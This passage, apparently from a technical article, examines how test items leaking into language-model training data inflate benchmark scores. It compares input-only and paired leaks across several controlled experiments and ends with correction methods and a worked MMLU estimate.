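Each gradient (∇) lists how strongly, and in which direction, each weight affects the quantity written after the symbol. The product of the two gradients is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. If this product is positive, a step that makes the question more probable also makes the answer more probable. Hu and colleagues calculated the product for 400 batches of question-answer pairs with Llama 3.1 8B, and it was zero or positive in 98.75% of them.

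Training on a leaked question can raise the probability of its answer, but this doesn't guarantee a higher score, because a wrong answer on the same topic and in the same style may also become more probable. To change the result of a multiple-choice item, training has to raise the probability of the correct option relative to the others. A net increase in the correct answer's probability doesn't show that this has happened.

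The method roughly doubled some scores on specialist subjects. In medicine, for example, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 0.127 to 0.237. But this score measures how much the model's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a model can raise it by using the right vocabulary and length without getting more facts right. GSM8K is a stricter test because the scorer checks the final number. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

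| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.6 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1 | 80.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.6 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8 | 84.2 |

Only the smallest model improved by more than 5 points. Dubey's design would have included a comparison with training on other maths questions. Without one, we can't tell how much of these gains depended on the test questions themselves.

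### Facts in a leaked passage

A leaked input can also teach the model facts. For example, each of the QNLI sentences that Dodge and colleagues found in C4 states something about the world. Knowing these facts may not help much in a reading test that supplies the passage anyway, but the model could then answer from memory, which is a problem if the test is supposed to measure reading. Evaluators can check for this by asking the questions without the passage, or by changing a fact in the passage and seeing whether the model's answer changes with it.

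The input of one item can also contain the answer to another. Suppose a physics question begins "Sound travels through air at 343 metres per second" and asks how far away a storm is, while another question in the same benchmark asks for the speed of sound in air. If only the questions leak, the training data still contains the answer to the second question. A search that looks for each question next to its own answer would miss this.

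### Generating the missing answers

Unlike a student who gets the exam questions a week early, a model cannot look up the answers to leaked inputs during ordinary pretraining. But a developer can add a step that supplies the labels, and the model then trains on inputs and labels together.

The simplest way to get labels for leaked inputs is to ask a stronger model. Suppose a developer collects questions from the web, has a stronger model answer them, and trains a new model on the results. If the questions include benchmark items that the stronger model gets right 90% of the time, a new model that memorises the stronger model's answers will score 90% on those items, even if it would otherwise have scored 60%. The developer may not know that any of the questions came from a benchmark. A search of the original web pages would find only input contamination.

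Some developers deliberately train models on benchmark inputs. Dubey mentions Gemma 2, a 2024 Google model trained on prompts from LMSYS, a chatbot benchmark.

The generated labels can also belong to a different task. *Transductive Auxiliary Task Self-Training for Neural Multi-Task Models* (2019) describes a method in which one model labels the test sentences for a related task and another model trains on those labels. On average, this improved accuracy by up to 9.56 points at labelling the grammatical relations between words, and by up to 13.03 points at labelling their meanings. The method doesn't need correct test labels for either task.

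### Rewarding the majority answer

A model can even generate useful labels for itself. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced a form of reinforcement learning that uses only the test questions. It works like this:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a test question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response.
3. The program treats the most common answer as the correct one.
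4. It gives a reward of 1 to each response with that answer and 0 to the rest.
5. The training procedure uses 32 of the responses to adjust the model's weights, making rewarded responses more probable.
6. The updated model goes through the questions again, so the majority answers can change.

Zuo and colleagues then tested each model on the same questions. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training. AMC is an easier American mathematics competition than AIME, and GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

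| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers as labels gave only slightly higher accuracy than training it with the majority answers. For this model and benchmark, the questions alone therefore improved accuracy almost as much as the questions with their answers.

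The training was far more intensive than the exposure a model gets from an accidental leak. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through AIME 2024, so the model wrote 5,120 responses to each problem, and it took the test soon afterwards. TTRL shows how much a developer can gain by deliberately training on test questions, but not how much a model gains when the questions happen to be in its pretraining data.

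Some of the improvement also had little to do with the particular questions. Training on one benchmark raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on the others too. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, so a lack of mathematical knowledge can't explain its low score on the easy ones. Its responses to the easy problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy rose to 71.2%, probably partly because the model had learned to finish its answers.

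Earlier leaks may also have contributed. If Qwen2.5 had memorised some of the MATH-500 answers, as Wu and colleagues suspect, majority voting could help it produce them. This explanation is less likely for Llama 3.1 8B, which completed few of the problems from memory but still gained 15 points.

### When the majority is wrong

Majority voting gives a wrong label whenever the most common answer is wrong, but most of the rewards can still be correct. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was initially correct for 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call the explanation a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 20, and ten responses give 12 three times, 20 once and six other numbers once each. The program wrongly takes 12 as the label, but it still correctly gives the six other wrong answers a reward of 0.

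This makes the rewards look more useful than they are. If the model solves 13% of the problems, a program that always gave a reward of 0 would be correct about 87% of the time, but the model would learn nothing from it. In the example, the only responses that earn a reward are wrong. The improvement is more likely to come from problems where the majority answer is right.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separated two causes of wrong labels. One is bad luck in sampling: the model favours the correct answer, but a wrong one happens to get more votes. The other is that the model really does favour a wrong answer. For questions with two possible answers, let r be the probability that a response is correct and m the number of responses. The probability that the vote differs from the answer the model favours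 is at most

exp(−2m(r − ½)²).

If r is 60%, the majority of 65 responses is wrong at most 27% of the time, and the majority of 257 is wrong at most 0.6% of the time. But if r is 40%, those are the limits on how often the majority is right, so collecting more responses makes a wrong label more likely.

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with much less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. This may be why TTRL did better on competition problems, where the answer can be almost any number, than on GPQA, where all the wrong votes go to a few options. Difficulty also matters, since training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500 added 45 points on the easiest problems but only 17 on the hardest.

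A wrong majority answer can also reinforce itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cases in which a popular wrong answer earned rewards and gained a larger share of the votes in each round. It proposes checking answers with an external tool. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes giving positive rewards only when agreement is strong, and also training the model away from answers that are probably wrong.

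Wang and colleagues reduced the influence of questions on which the votes were divided. Their method matched or beat the best earlier one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. However, it can't correct a wrong answer that most responses agree on, because the votes look the same as they would for a correct answer. Detecting the error requires labels or some other outside check.

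## Measuring how much each kind of leak raises scores

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak by including test items in one model's training data and leaving them out of another's. Jiang and colleagues did this by pretraining three versions of GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. The first version's data included no test items, the second's included only the inputs of the test items, and the third's included the inputs with the test prompt and the labels. The table shows each version's scores, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

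| Benchmark | Measure | No leak | Inputs only | Inputs, prompt and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | accuracy (%) | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU | accuracy (%) | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| SQuAD | F1 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1 | 24.8 | 26.8 | 28.8 |

F1 and ROUGE-1 run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words an answer or summary shares with the reference.

On SST-2, the inputs alone seem to have helped more than the inputs with their labels. But all three versions scored below the 55.8% that always answering "positive" would score on the items Jiang and colleagues used. They also list accuracy for each of ten prompts, apparently from a single run. The clean model scored between 43.0% and 44.5% on every prompt, close to the 44.2% that always answering "negative" would score. The leaks may therefore have changed which label the model favours without making it better at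 judging reviews. Across these ten prompts, the version with labels averages 52.0% and the version with inputs alone 49.8%, which reverses the order in the main results. On MMLU, guessing would score 25%, so no version learned to do the task.

The other two benchmarks are more informative. The inputs alone account for 0.7 of the 2.4 points gained on SQuAD and about half of the 4 points gained on CNN/DailyMail. A news summary reuses many words from its article, so training on the articles may raise the word-overlap score even if no summaries leaked. However, the version with labels also had the test prompt in its training data, so part of its extra gain could come from exposure to the format. No version was trained on other articles or passages of the same kind, so the experiment can't show whether the exact test inputs mattered.

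Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of copies of the leaked text in the training data. On SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD, scores rose up to about 10 copies and then fell, and at 20 copies some were lower than without a leak. On AG News, a set of news stories to sort by topic, neither kind of leak raised scores much. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the original training text already contained AG News, which would mean they had no clean model to compare with.

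### Separating a leak from ordinary improvement

Training on test items can also make a model better at the task itself, and that part of the gain isn't inflation. Kocyigit and colleagues designed their translation experiment to separate this improvement from inflation. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. Before adding any test items to the training data, they searched it for the test items, found about 10% of them, and dropped those from the tests. Each contaminated run then continued from a checkpoint of the clean model, with the same data in the same order except for the added items.

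They planted items from WMT'23, the 2023 edition of a yearly translation competition, and tested the models on WMT'24 as well, which none of them had trained on. If L is the BLEU score of the model with the leak and C that of the clean model, then

inflation ≈ (L₂₃ − C₂₃) − (L₂₄ − C₂₄).

The second bracket is the improvement on new sentences. If a leak raised the WMT'23 score by 12 points and the WMT'24 score by 2, the inflation would be about 10 points.

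When the leaked text contained both the source sentences and their translations, the 8-billion-parameter model gained up to 30 BLEU points on WMT'23. The smaller model gained at most about 9, and the larger model's gain was 2.5 times as big on average. Gains on WMT'23 exceeded those on WMT'24 by up to 26 points, and more copies of the leaked text widened this gap. When only the source sentences or only the translations leaked, some language pairs improved and others didn't, and extra copies had no clear effect. Any improvement was about the same on WMT'24, so by this measure leaked inputs caused almost no inflation.

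In two further conditions, the model trained on both the source and its translation as separate, unformatted texts. The "split" condition put the two texts in different batches (the groups of examples the model processes before each weight update), and the "batched" condition put them in the same one. Both conditions raised scores more than leaking the translation alone but less than leaking the formatted pair, and the batched condition had the larger effect. The extra gain over leaking the translation alone was also bigger in the larger model, so an unpaired leak may not be harmless. A model that can already translate may match a German sentence to the English one it memorised. But Kocyigit and colleagues made this comparison with a single copy planted late in training, and the formatted pair differs from the other conditions in format as well as pairing.

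A leak also had little effect in languages the model could barely translate. Apart from the leaked test pairs, the researchers did not intentionally train the models on Wolof, a West African language. After training on 100 copies of the test pairs, the larger model scored 1.8 BLEU on Wolof–English, compared with 1.5 for the clean model.

All these results come from one random seed and one order of the training data. Scores for individual language pairs also varied from checkpoint to checkpoint, so the averages are more reliable than the score for any single pair.

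Palavalli and colleagues used a different control. They continued pretraining GPT-2 Large on either test items or an equal number of other items from the same benchmark, then fine-tuned it on a third set. The table compares these models with one that was only fine-tuned. SAMSum contains summaries of chat conversations, and in the Children's Book Test, the model fills in a missing word in a story.

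| Benchmark | Measure | Fine-tuning only | Test items first | Other items first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | F1 | 55.7 | 65.1 | 64.5 |
| Children's Book Test | F1 | 19.8 | 53.9 | 45.1 |
| SAMSum | ROUGE-L | 25.8 | 27.0 | 26.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L | 18.2 | 19.5 | 18.9 |
| XSum | ROUGE-L | 19.8 | 20.1 | 20.0 |

On SQuAD, training on similar items rather than the leak accounted for 8.8 of the 9.4 points gained. The exception is the Children's Book Test, where training on the test items added almost 9 points more than training on similar items did. Without the comparison to similar items, the leak would seem to explain the whole improvement.

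Palavalli and colleagues didn't test leaks of inputs alone, because they don't count those as contamination. Their "masked" condition removes the article or passage and keeps the rest. For the summaries, this is output-only contamination, and scores were generally about the same as with fine-tuning alone, or lower. For SQuAD, it leaves the question and answer, and F1 fell to 51.9. Masked items from outside the test gave 59.0, so the leaked answers evidently didn't help. But on the Children's Book Test, masked test items gave 47.4 and masked outside items gave 40.2.

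In the "noised" condition, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers or summaries paired with the test inputs. Only 75% of its SQuAD answers exactly matched the references, yet this leak raised F1 to 64.7, almost as high as the leak with the true answers. A developer who generates labels for leaked questions can therefore get most of the effect of input-and-label contamination.

### How fine-tuning can hide a leak

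Palavalli and colleagues fine-tuned every contaminated model before testing it, which may have made the leaks seem to matter less than they would in a zero-shot test. Yang and colleagues found a clear case of this with programming tasks. They pretrained small versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on code that included leaked test items, then fine-tuned them on up to 100,000 labelled examples for 50 epochs (passes through the data). None of the four kinds of leak raised scores significantly, even when each input appeared next to its label.

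Without fine-tuning, the clean GPT-2 model scored 21.0 on translation from Java to C#, and the model with the paired leak scored 34.8. These scores use CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU that ignores very common sequences of code. After fine-tuning, both models scored 30.9, because the clean model had learned the task and the contaminated model had lost some of its advantage from memory.

To see how much fine-tuning this takes, they repeated the experiment with only 500 examples. The contaminated model generally stayed ahead for about five epochs, then the gap gradually closed. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning brought back a gap that had closed during later pretraining. A model's score after fine-tuning can therefore be a poor guide to whether the pretrained model had memorised the test.

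Yang and colleagues found no effect from leaked inputs in small models after fine-tuning, but the same procedure also hid a large paired (input-and-label) leak, which weakens their evidence. Their test without fine-tuning covered only paired leaks, so it doesn't show how leaked inputs alone would affect zero-shot scores.

Yang and colleagues' experiments with larger models are more useful here because they involved no fine-tuning. They used LLaMA with 33 billion parameters and StarCoder, a code model with 15.5 billion, whose training data is public. Retraining them would have cost too much, so they selected 100 pieces of leaked code for each task. For input-only contamination, they wrote the missing translation or description by hand. They compared the models' scores on the original items with those on altered versions, in which they had renamed functions and variables, for example from "fieldName"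 to "fieldIdentifier".

| What had leaked | Task | Relative change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | translating or describing code | −3.95% to 3.41% |
| Label only | translating or writing code | −9.19% to 1.29% |
| Both, unpaired | translating code | −7.60% to 4.65% |
| Both, paired | writing code | 5.62% to 21.82% |
| Both, paired | describing code | 6.50% to 18.43% |

Only the paired leaks had a statistically significant effect. The percentages are relative changes, and some of the scores were very low. The largest change, 21.82%, is a rise from 4.7 to 5.8 points.

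Describing code is the only task with results for both input-only and paired leaks. With only the Java function leaked, StarCoder scored 36.7 on the original items and 36.1 on the renamed ones. With the function and its description both leaked, it scored 47.9 on the original items and 40.4 on the renamed ones. The same kind of renaming lowered the score by 0.6 points after the input-only leak and 7.5 points after the paired leak, which is good evidence that the pairing mattered.

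The smaller effects are less certain. In the unpaired condition, LLaMA scored 24.80 on Python-to-Java translation with the original code and 26.54 with the renamed code. The scores hardly varied across the five runs, yet the paper reports a p-value of 1.000. Yang and colleagues describe their test as two-sided, but a one-sided test for gains would give this value. The leak is unlikely to have made the model worse, so the renaming probably changed the score by about 7%. A paired gain of 5.62% could have the same cause. The five runs also reused the same 100 items, so the p-values don't show whether the results would hold for other items.

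### Comparing leaked and clean items in existing models

For most models, outsiders can't plant a leak and have to compare scores on items that did and didn't leak. Li and colleagues did this for the Llama models, using the matches from their web search. These are the results for the largest, Llama-2 70B, on MMLU:

| MMLU questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No match | 68.8% |
| Question found without its answer | 56.7% |
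| Question found with its answer | 71.6% |

Taken literally, these figures would mean that training on questions without their answers lowered the model's accuracy on them by 12 points. The other base Llama models also did worse on the input-only questions than on the clean ones. Averaged over all seven models, accuracy was 52.8% on clean questions, 43.0% on input-only questions and 53.3% on paired ones.

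A more likely explanation is that the input-only questions are harder, partly because of their subjects. Li and colleagues also give accuracy for four groups of subjects. The input-only figures are all multiples of 1/66 for humanities, 1/339 for science and mathematics, 1/105 for social sciences and 1/176 for other subjects. These denominators imply 686 questions, about half of them in science and mathematics, where Llama-2 70B did worst. If the model were as accurate in each group as it was on clean questions, it would score 65.8% on this mix of subjects, so the mix explains about 3 of the 12 points.

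The search method may explain some of the rest, because it detected input-only leaks mainly for questions that were long compared with their answers. The questions it detected were therefore more likely to be long calculations with numerical answers, which were difficult for models of that period.

On ARC, most of the Llama models did better on the input-only questions, and Li and colleagues treat this as evidence that leaked inputs can give an unfair advantage. But the accuracies are all multiples of 1/24, so there were probably only 24 such questions. If a model gets about half of them right, the standard error is

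√(0.5 × 0.5 / 24) ≈ 0.10,

or 10 percentage points. Llama-2 70B scored 54.2% on these questions and 45.6% on the clean ones, a difference of two correct answers. Several models showing the same pattern adds little, because they all answered the same 24 questions.

The HellaSwag results have a different problem: the difference between clean and paired scores changes direction between the main table and the appendix for all seven base models. For Llama-2 70B, the main table shows a 7-point gain, from 77.3% on clean items to 84.6% on paired ones, while the appendix shows a small loss, from 88.5% to 87.0%. The base models' paired scores in the main table are multiples of 1/110, which suggests a sample of only 110 paired items. The 7-point gain therefore shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of a paired leak.

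On the Chinese benchmark C-Eval, Yi 6B scored 67.2% on clean questions and 81.2% on questions leaked with their answers. Two other models trained on a lot of Chinese scored 4 to 7 points higher on the leaked questions. Of two models trained mainly on English, Llama-2 7B scored 2 points higher and Mistral 7B scored 1 point lower. This fits Kocyigit and colleagues' finding that a model needs some knowledge of a language to benefit from a leak. But the questions people share online may also be the easiest ones for models that are good at Chinese.

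A comparison of this kind can also miss a leak completely. Jiang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on every SQuAD item with its answer, then sorted the items using Llama 2's matching rule. The model's F1 was 9.9 on the "clean" items and 10.2 on those with the most overlap. All the items had leaked, so there was no real clean group. If a search misses many leaks, similar scores in the two groups don't show that leaks had no effect.

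### The selection problem

People don't copy test items onto the web at random. Let G be the gain from a leak, and let A_L and A_C be the accuracy a model would have on the leaked and clean items if nothing had leaked. The gap that an evaluator measures is

(A_L + G) − A_C = G + (A_L − A_C).

If the leaked items are easier, A_L − A_C is positive and the gap overstates the gain. If they are harder, the gap understates the gain or even makes it look like a loss, as with the input-only MMLU questions.

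GPT-3's developers searched its training data for overlap with PIQA and flagged 29% of the items. GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the rest. PIQA's test labels were secret, and its makers released it after the developers had collected the training data, but that data contained some of the web pages that people had used to write the questions. The developers found a similar drop in a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorise. They suspected the gap arose because items copied from web pages were easier, but they couldn't prove this, so they marked GPT-3's PIQA score with an asterisk.

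An evaluator can roughly correct for differences in difficulty between leaked and clean items by comparing a large model with a small one. If the small model has memorised nothing, the gap between its scores on the two sets reflects only difficulty, and the evaluator can subtract it from the large model's gap. This assumes that the difference in difficulty changes both models' scores by the same amount, which may not be true, since a question can be easy for a large model and impossible for a small one.

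A model's score can still be too high after leaked items are removed. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy questions, of which a model would get 80% right, and 100 hard ones, of which it would get 40% right. The model's true score is 60%. If 50 of the hard questions leak and the model gets them all right, its score rises to 75%. Removing those 50 questions gives 67%, which is still too high because the remaining questions are easier on average than the full set.

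Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose a correction that keeps all the items. For each item, let y be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. Let m be the estimated probability that the item leaked, and c the estimated probability that the model would have got it right without a leak. The corrected score is the average over all items of

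m × c + (1 − m) × y.

In the example, m is 1 for the 50 leaked questions and 0 for the rest. The leaked questions then count as 40% correct instead of 100%, and the score returns to 60%.

To estimate m, the developer has to "spike" the training data by inserting some randomly chosen test items a known number of times. The developer can then check how strongly a probe such as Min-K% responds to items the model trained on. The items are chosen at random so that they are, on average, as difficult as those left out.

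Wei and colleagues tested the method on Hubble, a set of model pairs that differ only in whether their training data included planted test items. As few as 10 planted items were enough to calibrate a simple probe. With 64 or 256 copies of each planted item, the probes separated leaked from clean items almost perfectly. With one copy, they ranked a leaked item above a clean one only 52% to 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Estimating c takes far more data than estimating m. Outsiders can't use the method unless the developer has planted items in the training data.

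An outsider can instead rewrite each test question and compare the model's scores on the two versions, which avoids comparing different items. This works only if the rewrite changes what the model memorised. In an experiment reported in *CleanScore* (2026), a model trained on ARC questions followed by the text of the correct option. This leak raised its score by 49 points, but an audit with rewritten questions did not detect it. The rewrites kept the answer options word for word, and the scorer picked the option with the highest probability under the model, so memorising the answers helped equally on both versions.

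Comparing different models also has a selection problem. In *From Small to Large* (2026), models had to reconstruct medical questions from their answer options alone. They succeeded for 25% of the questions, and the models that reconstructed the most also answered the most correctly. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but so would general ability, because a better model is also better at guessing a question from distinctive options. For every model, the largest group was questions it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct, ranging from 55.9% of the questions for Llama 3.1 8B to 71.0% for Qwen 3.5 9B.

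### Leaked questions and reasoning models

The experiments that planted inputs without labels used small models or models from before 2025, none of which worked through problems at length before answering. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have planted questions without answers in a reasoning model's pretraining data. The closest evidence comes from deliberate training on test questions shortly before the test.

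*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) describes one such experiment with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The researchers trained the model on 83 unlabelled questions from the AMC mathematics competition, using the answers on which its own attempts agreed. Its score on those questions rose from 66.0 to 76.5. Two simpler methods that used the same questions reached 66.5 and 66.4, so the gain depended almost entirely on the method.

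Reinforcement learning with the true answers eventually gave a higher score on the AMC questions, but it needed about ten times as much computing power. The extra gain didn't carry over to other benchmarks, which suggests the model had adapted to those particular questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a related method that trains a model on one labelled example and then on its own majority answers to the test questions.

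Like the TTRL results, these suggest an upper range for what leaked questions can do, not the typical effect of an accidental leak.

### A worked estimate for MMLU

An evaluator who knows how many items leaked can combine the two kinds of contamination in one estimate:

inflation = (share paired × gain if paired) + (share input-only × gain if input-only).

Each gain is the number of percentage points that a leak adds to a model's accuracy on the leaked items, compared with the same model's accuracy on those items without the leak. Li and colleagues' web search gives shares of 24.3% and 4.8% for MMLU. The gains have to be assumed, because no experiment has measured them for a current model.

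Suppose a paired leak adds 10 points and an input-only leak adds 1. Then

inflation = (0.243 × 10) + (0.048 × 1) = 2.43 + 0.05 ≈ 2.5 points.

A reported score of 70% would correspond to about 67.5% without the leaks. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Gain if paired | Gain if input-only | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies, long training | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
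| Moderate effect | 10 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Many copies | 19 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Every leaked item correct | 31.2 | 31.2 | 9.1 |

Bordt and Pawelczyk measured the paired gains of 1 and 19 points for 4 and 144 copies, respectively, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The last row is an upper limit because a model with 68.8% accuracy on all items without a leak can gain at most 31.2 points.

Li and colleagues' raw gaps do not measure how much each kind of leak raises scores. For Llama-2 70B, the gaps are about +2.8 points for questions leaked with their labels and −12.1 for questions leaked without them, which gives an inflation of 0.1. The second gap is negative because those questions are harder, and it cancels most of the gain from the first.

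The input-only share is probably underestimated. But even if the true share were three times as high, an assumed gain of 1 point would add only 0.14 points to the score. For MMLU, the paired gain and the number of paired items affect the score much more.

The shares describe what was on the web, not what a particular developer trained on. A developer may have removed many of those pages or trained on a copy of the whole benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, for example, reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA in tests. If the paired share were 85%, a gain of 10 points on the leaked items would inflate the whole score by 8.5 points.

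The formula also assumes that a leaked item doesn't affect scores on the other items. In the experiments with reworded duplicates, though, scores on unleaked items from the same benchmark rose almost as much as scores on leaked ones. Unleaked items make up 70.9% of MMLU, so a 1-point gain on them would inflate the overall score by another 0.7 points.

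## Deciding whether a zero-shot or few-shot claim still holds

Lowering an MMLU score from 70% to 67.5% corrects the number, but it doesn't settle what the number is evidence for. People use zero-shot and few-shot scores to support at least three claims about a model:

- It will do about as well on new inputs of the same kind.
- It can do the task with no training on it, or with only a handful of labelled examples.
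- It is better than another model tested in the same way.

A leak can undermine one of these claims without affecting the others. Suppose a model trains on thousands of leaked questions with their answers, then scores just as well on newly written questions. It can clearly handle new inputs, but we can't claim that it does so without training on the task, because the leaked pairs were labelled examples and may have taught it how to answer such questions.

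If test inputs leaked together with their labels, part of the model's score may come from recall, so the score doesn't show how the model would do on new inputs. The description "zero-shot" is also wrong, even if the leak didn't change any answers. A comparison between models is unfair if only one of them was trained on the leaked pairs. It may be unfair even if both were, since the larger model in the WMT'23 experiment gained far more from the same leak.

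An input-only leak does less damage. It inflated scores little or not at all in the best-controlled experiments, so the claim about new inputs usually still holds. A comparison between models is at risk mainly when one was trained on much more of the task's text than the other. The claim about training is the hardest to judge, because the model has trained on the task's questions but not on their solutions.

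| Claim | Zero-shot or few-shot test, inputs leaked | Zero-shot or few-shot test, pairs leaked | Fine-tuned test, inputs leaked | Fine-tuned test, pairs leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does as well on new inputs | usually holds | unproven without fresh items | usually holds | unproven without fresh items |
| Needs little or no training on the task | needs a qualification | false | nobody claims this | nobody claims this |
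| Is better than another model | holds if both had similar text | unproven without fresh items | usually holds | unproven without fresh items |

### Dodge and colleagues' warning

Dodge and colleagues said that leaked training inputs are generally harmless for classification if the labels are missing, and noted that Gururangan and colleagues even recommend pretraining on them. But Dodge and colleagues warned that such a leak could be misleading in few-shot and zero-shot tests. They suggested that researchers carefully consider the common practice of using LAMA for zero-shot tests and GLUE for few-shot ones.

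They didn't explain why the type of test matters. The missing steps are probably these:

1. In fine-tuned testing, every model gets the labelled training set. A model that has already trained on the same inputs without labels has had nothing that the rules forbid.
2. A few-shot score comes with a number of examples, such as 32, and readers take the score as a measure of what the model can do with so little data.
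3. That number includes only labelled examples.
4. Unlabelled text from the task can also improve a model.
5. A model that trained on such text has therefore had more help than the number suggests.

A model that learns from a few labelled examples and a lot of unlabelled text is doing semi-supervised learning. If the unlabelled text consists of the test inputs, the learning is also transductive. Either way, the score no longer measures what the model can do with 32 labelled examples alone.

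The argument has a gap, because the recommendation is to pretrain on the unlabelled inputs of the training set, whereas the matches in C4 came from test sets. Nobody gets the test inputs in advance under the rules of a fine-tuned test. This may not matter much for classification, since Dubey found that the test inputs helped no more than other texts from the same source.

If other texts of the same kind help as much as the test inputs, as Dubey's result suggests, removing the test inputs from the training data won't restore a few-shot claim. A developer could delete every IMDB test review and still train on many thousands of other film reviews. Those reviews could help the model without being counted as few-shot examples, and a search for test items wouldn't find them.

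GLUE is a better example of the problem than LAMA, because the search found GLUE's inputs and none of its labels. LAMA's matches in C4 contain both inputs and labels, a leak that would matter in any kind of test.

### What unlabelled text can be worth

Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, showed how much a model can gain from unlabelled text when a method is designed to use it. Their method is called pattern-exploiting training, or PET. One of their tasks was to predict how many stars, from one to five, a reviewer gave a restaurant on the website Yelp. They wrote several patterns that turn a review into a sentence with a gap, for instance by adding "All in all, it was ___." They also chose a word for each rating, from "terrible" to "great". PET then works in three steps:

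1. For each pattern, train a copy of the language model on the few labelled reviews to fill the gap with the right word.
2. Use these models together to label a large collection of unlabelled reviews.
3. Train a final classifier on the newly labelled reviews.

A variant called iPET repeats the labelling several times with larger and larger collections, and it can start without any labelled examples. The table compares iPET's accuracy when it starts without examples to the accuracy of the same language model when it only fills the gaps, without further training. Yahoo is a set of questions to sort by topic.

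| Task | Gap-filling, average pattern | Gap-filling, best pattern | iPET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 33.8% | 40.8% | 56.7% |
| AG News | 69.5% | 79.4% | 87.5% |
| Yahoo | 44.0% | 56.4% | 70.7% |
| MNLI | 39.1% | 43.8% | 53.6% |

All of these results are zero-shot in the sense that they use no labelled examples. Yet on AG News, iPET did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled examples, which reached 86.9%. A high score can therefore come mostly from factors that the number of labels doesn't reflect.

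An accidental leak would help much less than this, because PET labels the texts and then trains on the labels. Schick and Schütze also tried pretraining the model on unlabelled Yelp reviews and then fine-tuning it in the ordinary way, which is closer to what happens in a leak. This improved accuracy, but it was still clearly lower than with PET.

Schick and Schütze's *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) compared PET with GPT-3 on SuperGLUE. Brown and colleagues had put 32 labelled examples in GPT-3's prompt, and PET also had 32 for each task. PET's model had 223 million parameters, 785 times fewer than GPT-3, and averaged 74.0 on the test sets, compared with 71.8 for GPT-3. But PET also used up to 20,000 unlabelled examples per task, taken from the training sets with the labels removed.

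The comparison isn't misleading, because Schick and Schütze disclosed the unlabelled examples and reported that PET can get similar results without them. A reader can decide whether 32 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled examples still count as few-shot learning. When task text leaks into pretraining data, the model may get the same kind of help without the reader knowing.

### Whether leaked inputs count as contamination

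Palavalli and colleagues don't count leaked test inputs as contamination, although they expect them to raise scores. Their definition usefully reserves "contamination" for leaks that reveal answers, which can make a test worthless. If leaked inputs also counted, almost every benchmark built from Wikipedia would be contaminated for almost every language model, and a warning about contamination would be of little use. Transductive learning is also a legitimate method, for instance when a company trains a model on the reviews it wants to process.

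However, the company needs predictions only for those reviews, and it knows what it trained the model on. People use a benchmark score to predict performance on other inputs, and they often don't know whether the test inputs were in the training data. Palavalli and colleagues don't count learning a task from other examples as contamination, but they say that it may violate the assumption behind a "zero-shot" result. Leaked inputs can likewise fall outside their definition and still make a zero-shot claim misleading.

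Image recognition researchers handle this by distinguishing two kinds of zero-shot learning. In their field, the term traditionally means recognising classes for which the model had no labelled images. For example, a model might train on labelled photographs of horses and tigers, with a list of each animal's features, and then have to recognise a zebra from its listed features. The learning is called *transductive* if the training data includes unlabelled images of the test classes, and *inductive* if it includes no images of them.

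In *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) found that adding unlabelled images of the test classes raised the accuracy of a method called GFZSL from 63.8% to 78.6% on Animals with Attributes 2, a collection of animal photographs. They treated this as a separate setting, not a violation of the rules. But they said it was no longer zero-shot learning if the image-processing part of a system had been pretrained on a dataset containing the test classes.

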